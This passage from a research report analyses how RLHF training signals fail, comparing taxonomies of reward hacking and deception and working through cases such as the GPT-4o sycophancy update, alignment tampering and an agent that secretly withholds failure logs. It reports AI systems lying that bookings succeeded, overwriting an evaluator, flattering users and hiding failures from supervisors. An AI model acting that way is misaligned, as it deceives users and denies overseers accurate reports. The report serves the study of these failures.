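- **Adversarial:** Someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

The regressional variant corresponds to random rater error. Suppose true quality and rating noise are independent, both follow bell curves, and quality averages zero. A response with an observed score *M* then has an expected true quality of

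*M* × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise have equal variance, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Averaging four independent raters cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so a response with an average score of 2 has an expected quality of 1.6. In both cases the noise inflates the highest scores, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

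Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect can't be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest variant to beat. Both can be true because high scores will always include some lucky noise, but a developer who knows the size of the noise can correct for it with the formula above. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the developer has little data from the range where the relationship no longer holds.

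*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. A reward model that learns to reward length will score longer answers higher even when they are no more informative. The accidental grading of chains of thought is arguably causal too. Developers who let rewards depend on the chain of thought alter their own measure of misbehaviour, like the teacher who changes grades.

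An adversary doesn't have to falsify a measure and can exploit its existing errors instead. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with two equations:

regulator's measure = regulator's goal + *X*
agent's measure = agent's goal × *X*

The regulator is whoever selects by the measure, and *X* is the error in that measure. To see how this could work in training, suppose raters give undeserved credit for a confident tone. A company that wants a chatbot to mention its product supplies 100 responses. The set looks balanced because only half of them mention the product, but those 50 are written confidently and the other 50 hesitantly. If the responses are otherwise equally good and the raters choose the best 50, they choose the confident ones, all of which mention the product. This can happen even when the raters judge honestly, and the company never has to change a label, so a developer who audits only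 the labels would miss the attack.

The adversarial class depends on who exploits an error, while the other three depend on how the measure fails. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this mixture in an earlier version of the scheme, though its author later minded it less. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary can use any of the other mechanisms. A model that exploits a shared rater bias may therefore belong to both the extremal and the adversarial class.

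The boundary also affects how to read experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its results were not expected to capture adversarial effects, because its models weren't powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies. Yet the 8-billion-parameter model that Williams and colleagues trained in 2024 learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Fairly small models like this one can qualify as adversarial if the term covers any behaviour that reliably exploits the evaluator, but the result may not count if the term requires a plan to manipulate the measure.

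### The actor with bad intent

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI. It groups together paths to harm that call for similar countermeasures, and one of the main criteria is which actor, if any, has bad intent.

| Risk area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes | A hostile user |
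| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | A hostile AI system |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | A complicated world |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture |

The framework's example of misalignment is a model that gives confident answers that hold up to human scrutiny but that it knows are wrong, so deception by a model counts as misalignment. A model that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance counts as a mistake instead.

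Shah and colleagues' distinction between misalignment and mistakes doesn't match the one between deception and degradation. They use "know" very broadly, to include a model with an instinctive bias and one that training has taught to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. A model that learned a harmful habit from biased raters could therefore count as misaligned even if neither it nor the raters tried to deceive anyone.

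The areas also describe what a system does, whereas a degraded training signal is one possible cause. Noisy feedback might leave a model ignorant of something and lead to a mistake, or it might prevent developers from noticing misalignment. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from their paper's scope because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from them much less likely. That judgement concerns errors a system makes unknowingly in use. It doesn't imply that degraded training signals are a minor problem, and the paper's plan for preventing misalignment begins with better oversight.

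Poisoned training data doesn't fit neatly into any of the four areas. The poisoner has bad intent but may never give the finished system an instruction. An attacker who later uses a planted trigger would be misusing the system, while harmful behavior that needs no trigger looks more like misalignment. Shah and colleagues say that the areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

### Two taxonomies from 2026

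*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies changes in scores, which avoids questions of intent. It compares a model's responses to the same prompt at two points in training and records whether the reward model's score and an outside judge's score rose or fell.

| Reward model's score | Judge's score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse |
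| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation |

Abahana also records "evaluator gaming" when two judges' scores move in opposite directions. The scheme is easy to automate and can find failures that averages miss. In 3 of 12 training settings, scores for individual prompts showed reward hacking that the average scores did not.

But the classes don't show why the scores changed. In the most aggressive training setting, 37 of 256 comparisons (14.45%) counted as reward hacking. Both scores moved in 120 comparisons. Among these, the reward model's score rose in 63 and the judge's fell in 64. If the two movements were unrelated, about 34 comparisons would have shown a rise in the first and a fall in the second (63 × 64 / 120), close to the 37 observed. Much of the apparent reward hacking could therefore be noise in the scores or in the sampled responses.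 The reward model may also have stopped tracking quality, which would be a real problem but wouldn't necessarily mean that the trained model had exploited it. The experiment used models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so its percentages may not apply to current systems.

A successful deception can look like stable alignment, because a judge who believes the model's false claims may give higher scores as the reward rises. The label "evaluator gaming" is also ambiguous, because two honest judges can disagree by chance.

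Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, instead sort reward hacking by what the model exploits:

- **Feature level:** Surface traits that earn approval, such as length, flattery and formatting.
- **Representation level:** Shortcuts in reasoning, such as guessing an answer and inventing an argument for it.
- **Evaluator level:** Blind spots in a reward model, judge or verifier. The examples include concealed errors.
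- **Environment level:** The tools, tests, logs or cameras on which the evaluation depends.

They explain all four with the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. An evaluator reduces many qualities of a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one score, so very different responses can receive the same score. For example, a checker that tests only the final answer can't distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one that reaches the same answer. Training then favours whichever response is easier to produce. As evaluators and models adapt to each other, they may come to share blind spots instead of correcting them.

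This account treats lost information as a cause of deception, whereas the working definitions treat degradation and deception as separate failures. The fabricated proof and the hidden error message both exploit information lost in compression. But some losses give a model nothing to exploit. If a program discards a fifth of all marks at random, for example, no style of answer can earn extra reward from the loss. The hypothesis applies best when the evaluator fails to distinguish particular bad behaviours from good ones, because a model can then learn the bad ones.

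Wang and colleagues also describe the four levels as an escalation that comes with greater capability. But the level a model reaches also depends on its access. The small model in Gupta and Joshi's survey that overwrote its evaluator reached the environment level once researchers gave it the access it needed.

### Fault tolerance and security

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A *fault* causes an *error* in the system's state, which can lead to a *failure* of the service the system provides. In training, a rater's accidental click would be a fault, the false label in the dataset an error, and the badly trained model a failure.

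Their scheme classifies causes and failures separately. Faults may be malicious or non-malicious, and failures may be signalled or unsignalled. Signalled and unsignalled failures closely match what this report calls flagged and silent loss. A program signals the failure if it marks a lost reward as missing, but not if it records a zero. A malicious fault can cause a signalled failure, as when a vandal smashes a camera and the screen goes blank, and an accident can cause an unsignalled one.

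Frameworks also distinguish faults by what the faulty component may do. After a *crash*, it stops responding. With a *Byzantine* fault, it may report anything, including different things to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The traitors represent components with arbitrary faults. The definition covers any behaviour, whatever the motive, so a damaged chip that sends inconsistent readings belongs to the same class as a hostile program.

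The difference affects how much redundancy a system needs. If up to *m* generals are traitors and messages are unsigned, the loyal ones are guaranteed to agree only if there are at least 3*m* + 1 generals in total. One traitor among three generals can prevent agreement, because a loyal general who hears conflicting accounts can't tell which of the other two is lying. An agent that collects all the reports itself needs only 2*q* + 1 observers to outvote *q* false reports, because it doesn't have to agree with anyone else about what the reports were. If faulty observers go silent but never send false reports, it needs *q* + 1.

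All three counts apply only when the number of faulty components is limited, so they don't cover a bias that affects every rater. In a realistic example from Casper and colleagues, annotators who have to choose text that satisfies certain constraints come to prefer evasive answers.

Security researchers classify attacks by the attacker's aim. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates attacks on *integrity*, which make a system produce wrong outputs that the attacker chooses, from attacks on *availability*, which make it work badly in general. It also covers attacks on privacy and attempts to misuse generative models. Poisoning can attack integrity or availability. The secret trigger that Rando and Tramèr planted attacks integrity, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A saboteur who reverses labels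 indiscriminately attacks availability.

A deliberate attack can aim only to degrade the signal, as the saboteur's does. Random reversals narrow the gap between two policies by the same amount whether a tired rater or a hostile one makes them. The saboteur's labels are hard to classify under the working definitions because each label is deliberately false, but together they don't favour any particular conclusion.

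### Six cases compared

The table applies each framework to the same six cases. The word after each framework's name gives its main basis for sorting. A dagger (†) marks a classification inferred from the framework's definitions. Unmarked classifications rest on the same case or a close equivalent in the source. "None" means the framework has no suitable class.

| Framework | Random rater error | Missing reward | Shared rater bias | Model hides failures | Poisoned preference set | Chain of thought graded by accident |
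|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues: location | Faulty learning† | Costly oversight | Wrong objective† | Wrong objective | None† | Wrong objective† |
| Casper and colleagues: location | Feedback, tractable | Feedback† | Feedback, tractable | Feedback, tractable or fundamental | Feedback, tractable | Reward model† |
| Hubinger and colleagues: location | Outer, if it changes what scores best† | Outer if recorded as zero, otherwise possibly inner† | Outer† | Outer or inner† | Outer† | Outer† |
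| Manheim and Garrabrant: cause | Regressional† | None† | Extremal or causal† | Adversarial† | Adversarial† | Causal† |
| Shah and colleagues: intent | Mistake† | Mistake† | Mistake or misalignment† | Misalignment | Misuse or misalignment† | Misalignment† |
| Abahana: effect | Any class† | Stagnation, if all rewards are missing† | Reward hacking, or stable alignment if the judge shares the bias† | Reward hacking, or stable alignment if the judge is fooled† | Depends on the test prompts† | Stable alignment, if the answers improve† |
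| Wang and colleagues: location | None† | None† | Feature | Evaluator or environment | Evaluator† | Evaluator† |
| Fault-tolerant computing: intent and detectability | Non-malicious, unsignalled† | Non-malicious, signalled only if marked† | Non-malicious, unsignalled† | Unsignalled, motive unclear† | Malicious, unsignalled† | Non-malicious, unsignalled† |
| NIST: intent | None† | None† | None† | None† | Integrity or availability | None† |

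Many of the disagreements arise because the frameworks describe different parts of the same event. For the model that hides failures, Amodei and colleagues locate the fault in an objective that rewards concealment, while Shah and colleagues point to what the model knows, and both descriptions can be true. A poisoned preference set can likewise be a malicious fault in the feedback stage, the cause of an outer gap, and an attack on integrity.

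Other disagreements affect how serious a failure appears. Casper and colleagues cite the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball as an example of limited observation, a problem they consider tractable. Wang and colleagues place camera-angle tricks at the environment level, alongside rewritten tests and reward tampering. Someone using the first classification might install another camera, while someone using the second might suspect the model of attacking its evaluation. The hand's movement doesn't establish which reading is right.

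Frameworks that classify failures by intent require evidence that the training record rarely contains. Developers can usually find out which stage produced a false label, but the record looks the same whether the labeler was careless or malicious. Classifying by effect avoids this problem, but the result depends on the judge. If a second judge rejects a false claim that the first accepted, the same change in the model is classified as reward hacking instead of stable alignment.

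Missing rewards fit poorly into most of the schemes. Amodei and colleagues cover rewards that the agent seldom sees, but they don't separately classify a missing reward that software records as zero. Only fault-tolerant computing makes that distinction directly.

This report's provisional test sorts errors by whether they depend on the behaviour being evaluated, and none of the frameworks does this. Manheim and Garrabrant's comes closest, since its regressional variant assumes independent noise and its other variants involve a relationship that selection or intervention can break.

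Accidental grading of the chain of thought is the hardest case to classify, because it may harm the oversight report more than the model's answers. Abahana's judges, for example, rated only the replies. If training made the replies more helpful and the reasoning less candid, both scores would rise and the method would record stable alignment. Shah and colleagues warn that training on a monitor's output could teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, but they present this as a precaution against misalignment and have no separate class for a developer who damages the monitor's evidence by mistake.

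## Cases where deception and degradation cannot be separated

Under the working definitions, a deceptive failure requires a false signal and a source or judged model that chose or learned to mislead. Degradation requires a loss of information and no aim to mislead. Some faults fit both definitions, and others fit neither.

### Noise that flatters the winner

Suppose a developer scores 100 candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The error in a randomly chosen response's score averages zero. The top-scoring response, however, is usually both good and lucky. Because quality and noise have equal variance, noise accounts for half of its score on average.

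| Candidates | Average top score | Average true quality of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Nobody misled anyone, but a developer who takes the winning score at face value will overrate the winner almost every time, because picking the highest score favors upward errors. The noise fits the definition of degradation. If each candidate counts as a policy, the winner also meets both conditions for deceptive inflation on average, since it looks better than the truly best candidate and the developer overestimates it by more.

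A defender of the distinction can reply that the signal is only degraded, and that the false belief arises later, when the developer reads the winning score like any other score. Halving the winning score removes the error on average. The extra candidates are still useful, because adding them keeps raising the winner's true quality. The case also passes the provisional test, which depends on whether errors change which behaviour wins, not on how good the winner is.

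That reply works only for well-behaved noise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and always preferred the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no random errors. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to select responses, and checked the selected responses against the large model. The large model's score first rose and then fell as selection became stronger. For picking the best of *n* responses, the gain followed

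gain in true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted their results for *n* up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise would never make the true score fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the small reward models were trained on. A fixed discount can't turn a falling curve into a rising one, so the defender's correction fails where selection is strongest.

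The effect of reward errors also depends on how rare extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are less rare. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, a policy can reach any level of quality as the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn unlimited reward while being no better than the starting model.

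An invented example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², so one response in a million has an error above 1,000. If a policy produces such responses 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least about 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses, its average reward again rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.001. Its true quality barely changes, because almost all its responses are the same as before.

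Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that one model overrated. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. They add that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, so their reassuring result may not apply. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, prevents unlimited inflation for a class of such errors.

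A more recent result supports the comparison with picking a lucky winner. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat responses as independent draws from a bell curve and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* the allowed KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. They then had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward that smaller reward models could reach grew roughly with √(ln *M*), which rises by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold.

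The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but the noise mostly reversed choices between responses of nearly equal quality, which makes the result less impressive. Growth proportional to ln *M* fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The law describes the peak of the curve, so it doesn't explain the fall that follows.

Selection can also make honest mistakes resemble concealment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimisation will concentrate AI research agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Suppose 100 drafts each contain one error, obvious in 50 of them and subtle in the other 50, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The drafts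 that pass contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, so the subtle share rises from 50% to 90%. Someone who saw only those drafts might suspect that their author had been hiding mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

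OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and gave no weights or measurements.

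The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| 20% | **0.74** | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | **0.72** |

The highest-scoring answer changes when the ratings carry more than a third of the weight, although neither signal has changed. Dilution alone wouldn't cause this, because if the added signal gave every answer 0.5, the candid answer would still win at any weight below 100%.

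Neither definition covers the whole case. The main signal lost influence, which is a form of degradation, but the result was a consistent push toward flattery. Users who click thumbs-up on an answer they like report their reaction honestly, but the model learned to please them, and OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". When such an answer confirms a false belief, training has produced deception in the functional sense, even though neither signal contained a lie.

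We can't tell which class the failure belongs to, even though we can fairly describe it as two faults, a systematic error in users' ratings and a dilution of the main signal. The ratings did no visible harm while the main signal outweighed them, and diluting that signal did harm only because of what the ratings favoured.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because some of them relied on similar information. Before release, the company tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between responses and their usage. The model also did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

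*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that ordinary preference comparisons produce flattery because they lose information. A rater's single choice between two responses discards most of what the rater thought about them, but a liking for agreement still comes through because agreement tends to go with perceived quality. On this view, collecting more comparisons can't help. The paper offers this as an explanation of earlier findings and doesn't test it in a new experiment.

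### Alignment tampering

A bias can spread through training even when every preference label is correct. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a model whose better answers also contained an irrelevant bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you". The good responses mentioned "AI" unnecessarily, and the poor ones didn't. The trained model mentioned AI in 42.4% of its responses to such prompts and in 11.8% of its other responses.

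The researchers then ran the usual RLHF procedure. The model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom responses became a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time, so the imbalance did not come from it favoring the word itself. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

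These pairs didn't distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for the word, so a reward model trained on them learned to reward both. When two responses had similar content, it scored the one with the word higher in 76.9% of cases. The table shows how the bias then spread. "Best of 16" means the reward model picked one of 16 responses.

| Experiment | Share of responses with the bias |
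|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization | 19.4% → 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% → 60% |
| Best of 16, when the bias did not depend on "can you" | 45.4% → 97.2% |
| Best of 16, when biased responses were only slightly better | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| Best of 16, when biased responses were no better | No increase |
| Reinforcement learning of an unaltered Qwen3-4B on the biased preferences | 10.0% → 21.4% |
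| Reinforcement learning of an unaltered Llama-3.2-3B on the biased preferences | 11.0% → 15.0% |

Selection explains much of this. If 45.4% of responses have the bias, the chance that at least one of two has it is 1 − 0.546², or 70%. If the reward model always chose a biased response when either of the two had the bias, 70% of the chosen responses would be biased. The observed share was close to that, at 65%.

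*Alignment Tampering* found the same pattern with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and talk of self-preservation. The researchers tested these nine only by selecting among responses from models they had already trained to express them, so the paper's plain-language summary overstates the evidence when it says that trained assistants came to pursue hidden goals.

"Tampering" is a doubtful name for what happened. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that the effect needs no "model awareness of training", and they built the link between bias and quality themselves. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent tampers with a reward function by influencing it in a way that breaks the designers' assumptions. Designers expect a model's own responses to supply the comparisons, but they may also assume that a preference for a response reflects only its merits, and the model's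 responses broke that assumption. The definition therefore arguably fits, but the word ordinarily implies a purpose, which nobody has shown. Statisticians would call this confounding, because two properties occur together and nobody can tell from the data which one mattered.

"Deception" is the wrong description because the labels were honest and nothing in the experiment shows an intent to deceive. "Degradation" fits better because the labels recorded which response was better but not why. It still doesn't fit fully, since random noise and shortages of data don't usually push a model toward promoting Tesla.

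The bias also spread when the researchers selected responses with four independent reward models that preferred responses without the word "AI". These reward models chose biased responses because those responses were better in other ways. This result is hard to explain as a systematic error that the reward model made after the comparisons lost information. The signal may have been right each time, and the fault may have been in the model generating the responses, which produced none that were both good and unbiased.

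For the same reason, the remedies that Hahm and colleagues tried involved a trade-off between limiting the bias and improving the model. Two specialised reward models limited the bias to 59% and 67% of responses, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third, the bias reached 100% of responses, and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons.

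An attacker could link bias to quality through the training data, a model could in principle do so on purpose by writing well only when it expressed a certain view, and ordinary training might do so by accident. All three could produce the same preference data. Hahm and colleagues don't know whether such a link arises without deliberate effort, so their experiment shows its effect but not how common it is.

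### Misleading by silence

A hypothetical agent makes a backup every night and logs whether it succeeded. One backup in ten fails. The network also loses a fifth of all log entries at random, and the supervisor knows this. When an entry is missing, the supervisor concludes that there is a 10% chance that the backup failed, the same as the overall failure rate.

Now suppose the agent stops writing entries for failures. Over 100 nights, the log is missing entries for all 10 failures and about 18 of the 90 successes, so the true chance that a night with no entry was a failure is 10/28, or about 36%. Every entry in the log is true and the supervisor can see each gap, but the supervisor still believes that chance is 10%.

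| What the agent does | Chance of failure on a silent night | What the supervisor believes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 10% | 10% |
| Deletes some of its entries at random | 10% | 10% |
| Secretly withholds every failure | 36% | 10% |
| Announces that it will not report failures, and doesn't | 36% | 36% |

An agent that secretly withholds records of failures doesn't clearly fit the definition of either deception or degradation. It aims to mislead, so this isn't degradation, but it has asserted nothing false. Even when the loss is flagged, the supervisor is misled, because the agent chose which records to withhold based on their content.

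A defender can answer that silence is part of the signal whenever the receiver has a settled way of interpreting it. The supervisor reads a gap as a random network loss, so an agent that chooses when to leave gaps sends a false signal. This seems right, but it makes deception depend on the receiver's expectations, so anyone deciding whether a silent source deceives has to know what those expectations were. The same empty log is deceptive to a supervisor who expects reports of failures but not to one who has heard the announcement.

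The agent that deletes entries at random is harder to classify as a case of deception or degradation. It deliberately reduces what the supervisor can learn, but it doesn't favour any false conclusion. Perhaps it dislikes supervision, or wants to save storage. The working definitions count this as degradation, provided that "no aim to mislead" allows for other aims. Yet the same agent might delete entries at random for a month so that its supervisor gets used to gaps, and then start hiding failures. The early deletions would then be part of a deception, even though they were just as random.

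A source can also give a vague report instead of leaving facts out. "At least half of the backups succeeded" is true whether 51% or 100% succeeded. If the agent always reports this way, the supervisor merely learns less, but if it does so only after a bad month, the vagueness misleads anyone who doesn't know about the switch. A supervisor reading a nearly empty chain of thought is similarly unsure whether the model usually writes this little or whether the brevity depends on what it would otherwise have written.

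### A bias that every rater shares

Averaging ratings reduces raters' independent errors but not a bias they all share. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Adding raters then makes a majority vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, with a probability of 75% for 11 raters and 98% for 101.

When most raters share a bias, their agreement can be mistaken for quality. If 90% of raters choose the wrong one of two answers, two raters picked at random agree 82% of the time, more often than InstructGPT's contractors did. A developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the majority would then remove those who answered correctly.

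*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats random and systematic human errors separately. It models a person as a source of random answers, so an oversight method can overcome noise by asking often enough. The method must also be robust to the person's systematic errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can also cause systematic errors in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Replacing people with AI judges may not help. Bowkis and colleagues note that shared weights and training data may make errors in AI outputs more similar than errors in human ones, so a panel of ten copies of one model may be little better than a single judge.

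Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a shared preference for agreement affects a model. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and compare responses that agree with the user with responses that correct the mistake. If *P* is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response in such a pair, the bias is

the average of ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) over all such pairs

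When the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing response are positive and the usual logistic formula fits their choices, the reward model gives agreement a higher average reward than correction, even with unlimited data. Agreement can win most choices and still get the lower average reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in each of nine pairs and 1% prefer it in a tenth. Agreement wins 54% of all choices, but the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.1, so the reward model favours correction.

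Optimisation can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that in each pair of responses, 60% of raters prefer the one that agrees, which gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.41, and that the starting model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time. Training that maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × 0.41). A larger β here means stronger optimisation. With β = 5, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.9, and the model agrees with false beliefs 65% of the time.

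To see how often reward models favour agreement, researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new responses, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This result counts against the broad claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, since comparisons evidently preserved a preference for correction in most cases. It doesn't directly measure raters' bias, because a reward model can also favour agreement for other reasons.

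Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may want to seem supportive or may share the user's false belief. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they haven't tested this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that changes in a rater's state are a separate source of bias that a reward model could learn. If fatigue shifted everyone's choices the same way late in the day, raters would share that bias too.

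A bias that raters share fits neither the definition of deception nor that of degradation. Nobody aims to mislead, and the raters' choices may be clear, consistent and complete. The working definitions never claimed to cover everything, but this gap matters more than the flipped sign in OpenAI's early experiment, which also fell outside both, because flipped signs are rare accidents and human raters always share some biases. But once training has taught a model to confirm false beliefs because raters like it, the model is then deceptive under the functional definition, even though no particular training step marks the change.

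### Four questions instead of two labels

We can describe all these cases more accurately by asking separately whether anyone aimed to mislead, whether the errors favour a particular result, whether they depend on what the policy does, and whether the evaluator would notice them.

| Case | Aim to mislead | Favours a result | Depends on the policy | Noticeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise | No | Yes, after selection | No | Yes, by scoring the winner again |
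| GPT-4o update | None known | Yes, flattery | Yes | Barely, before release |
| Bias that accompanies quality | None needed | Yes, the bias | Yes | Not from the labels |
| Selective silence | Yes | Yes, apparent success | Yes | Gaps yes, their cause no |
| Random deletion by the source | No, or only later | No | No | Yes, if gaps are visible |
| Shared rater bias | No | Yes, whatever raters like | Yes | Not from agreement |

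"Deceptive" suggests that the answer to the first three questions is yes and the answer to the last is no, while "degraded" suggests that the answer to the first three is no. Most of the rows above match neither pattern, so someone who knows only the label is likely to guess the other answers wrong. A developer who learns that nobody intended GPT-4o's flattery might wrongly expect more user ratings to average it out. Another who finds a bias spreading through preference data might search for a scheming model that doesn't exist.

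A developer can check whether errors favour a result, or vary with the policy's behaviour, by comparing observed rewards with careful judgments of the same responses. Intent requires different evidence and is much harder to establish. It also often makes no difference to the outcome. The factor J, for example, depends only on the error rates.

One reason to keep the distinction between deception and degradation is that several features tend to occur together. Selection makes random errors systematic, a policy that can find an error starts to produce it more often, and a check that relies on the same signal misses the result. A single word for this combination is useful even if some cases have only part of it.

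The two kinds of fault also respond differently to correction. Repairing a broken sensor doesn't lead it to develop a new fault, but Williams and colleagues' booking model switched to talking users out of their trips once a filter caught its lies. The model may have had no intentions. It adapted because training still rewarded misleading the user, and the working definition counts this as deceptive because it includes the phrase "or learned to do so in training". The most useful distinction may therefore be whether an optimising process keeps pushing towards the error, regardless of intent.

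Even this line is imperfect, because a fault can cross it during training. Raters' preference for agreement is only a bias at first, but the model may later learn to exploit it. Intent still matters for responsibility. A tired rater and a paid saboteur can submit identical files, but an employer has good reason to treat them differently. For predicting what a faulty signal will do to a model, though, the four questions are a safer guide than the labels "deception" and "degradation", which are best kept for clear cases.

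## Telling the two apart and choosing a remedy

A developer who doubts a training signal can regrade some outputs, compare error rates over time, change one thing the grader sees, or look for a pattern in missing reports. These checks can show where the signal is wrong and which behaviour benefits from the error, but they rarely show whether a person or a model meant to mislead.

### Four checks

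Regrading means having someone with more time or evidence judge a sample of outputs again. For the model that lied about bookings, the second grader would also see the booking tool's error messages. The sample has to include outputs the first evaluator rejected, because false negatives can only be found among those. Having the first evaluator repeat the marking also helps. Suppose an evaluator approved 100 outputs and approves 95 of them again, but the better-informed grader accepts only 60. Most of the 40 mistakes are probably systematic, because if they were mostly random, the evaluator would have rejected many of those outputs the second time.

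Adding more judges with the same information is no substitute for regrading. If a response's true quality is 5 and every judge scores it 7, the scores are the same as if its quality were 7 and every judge were right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions. A regrader's errors also look like errors that all the judges share. Two regraders with unrelated errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tested two language models from different families as possible regraders. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

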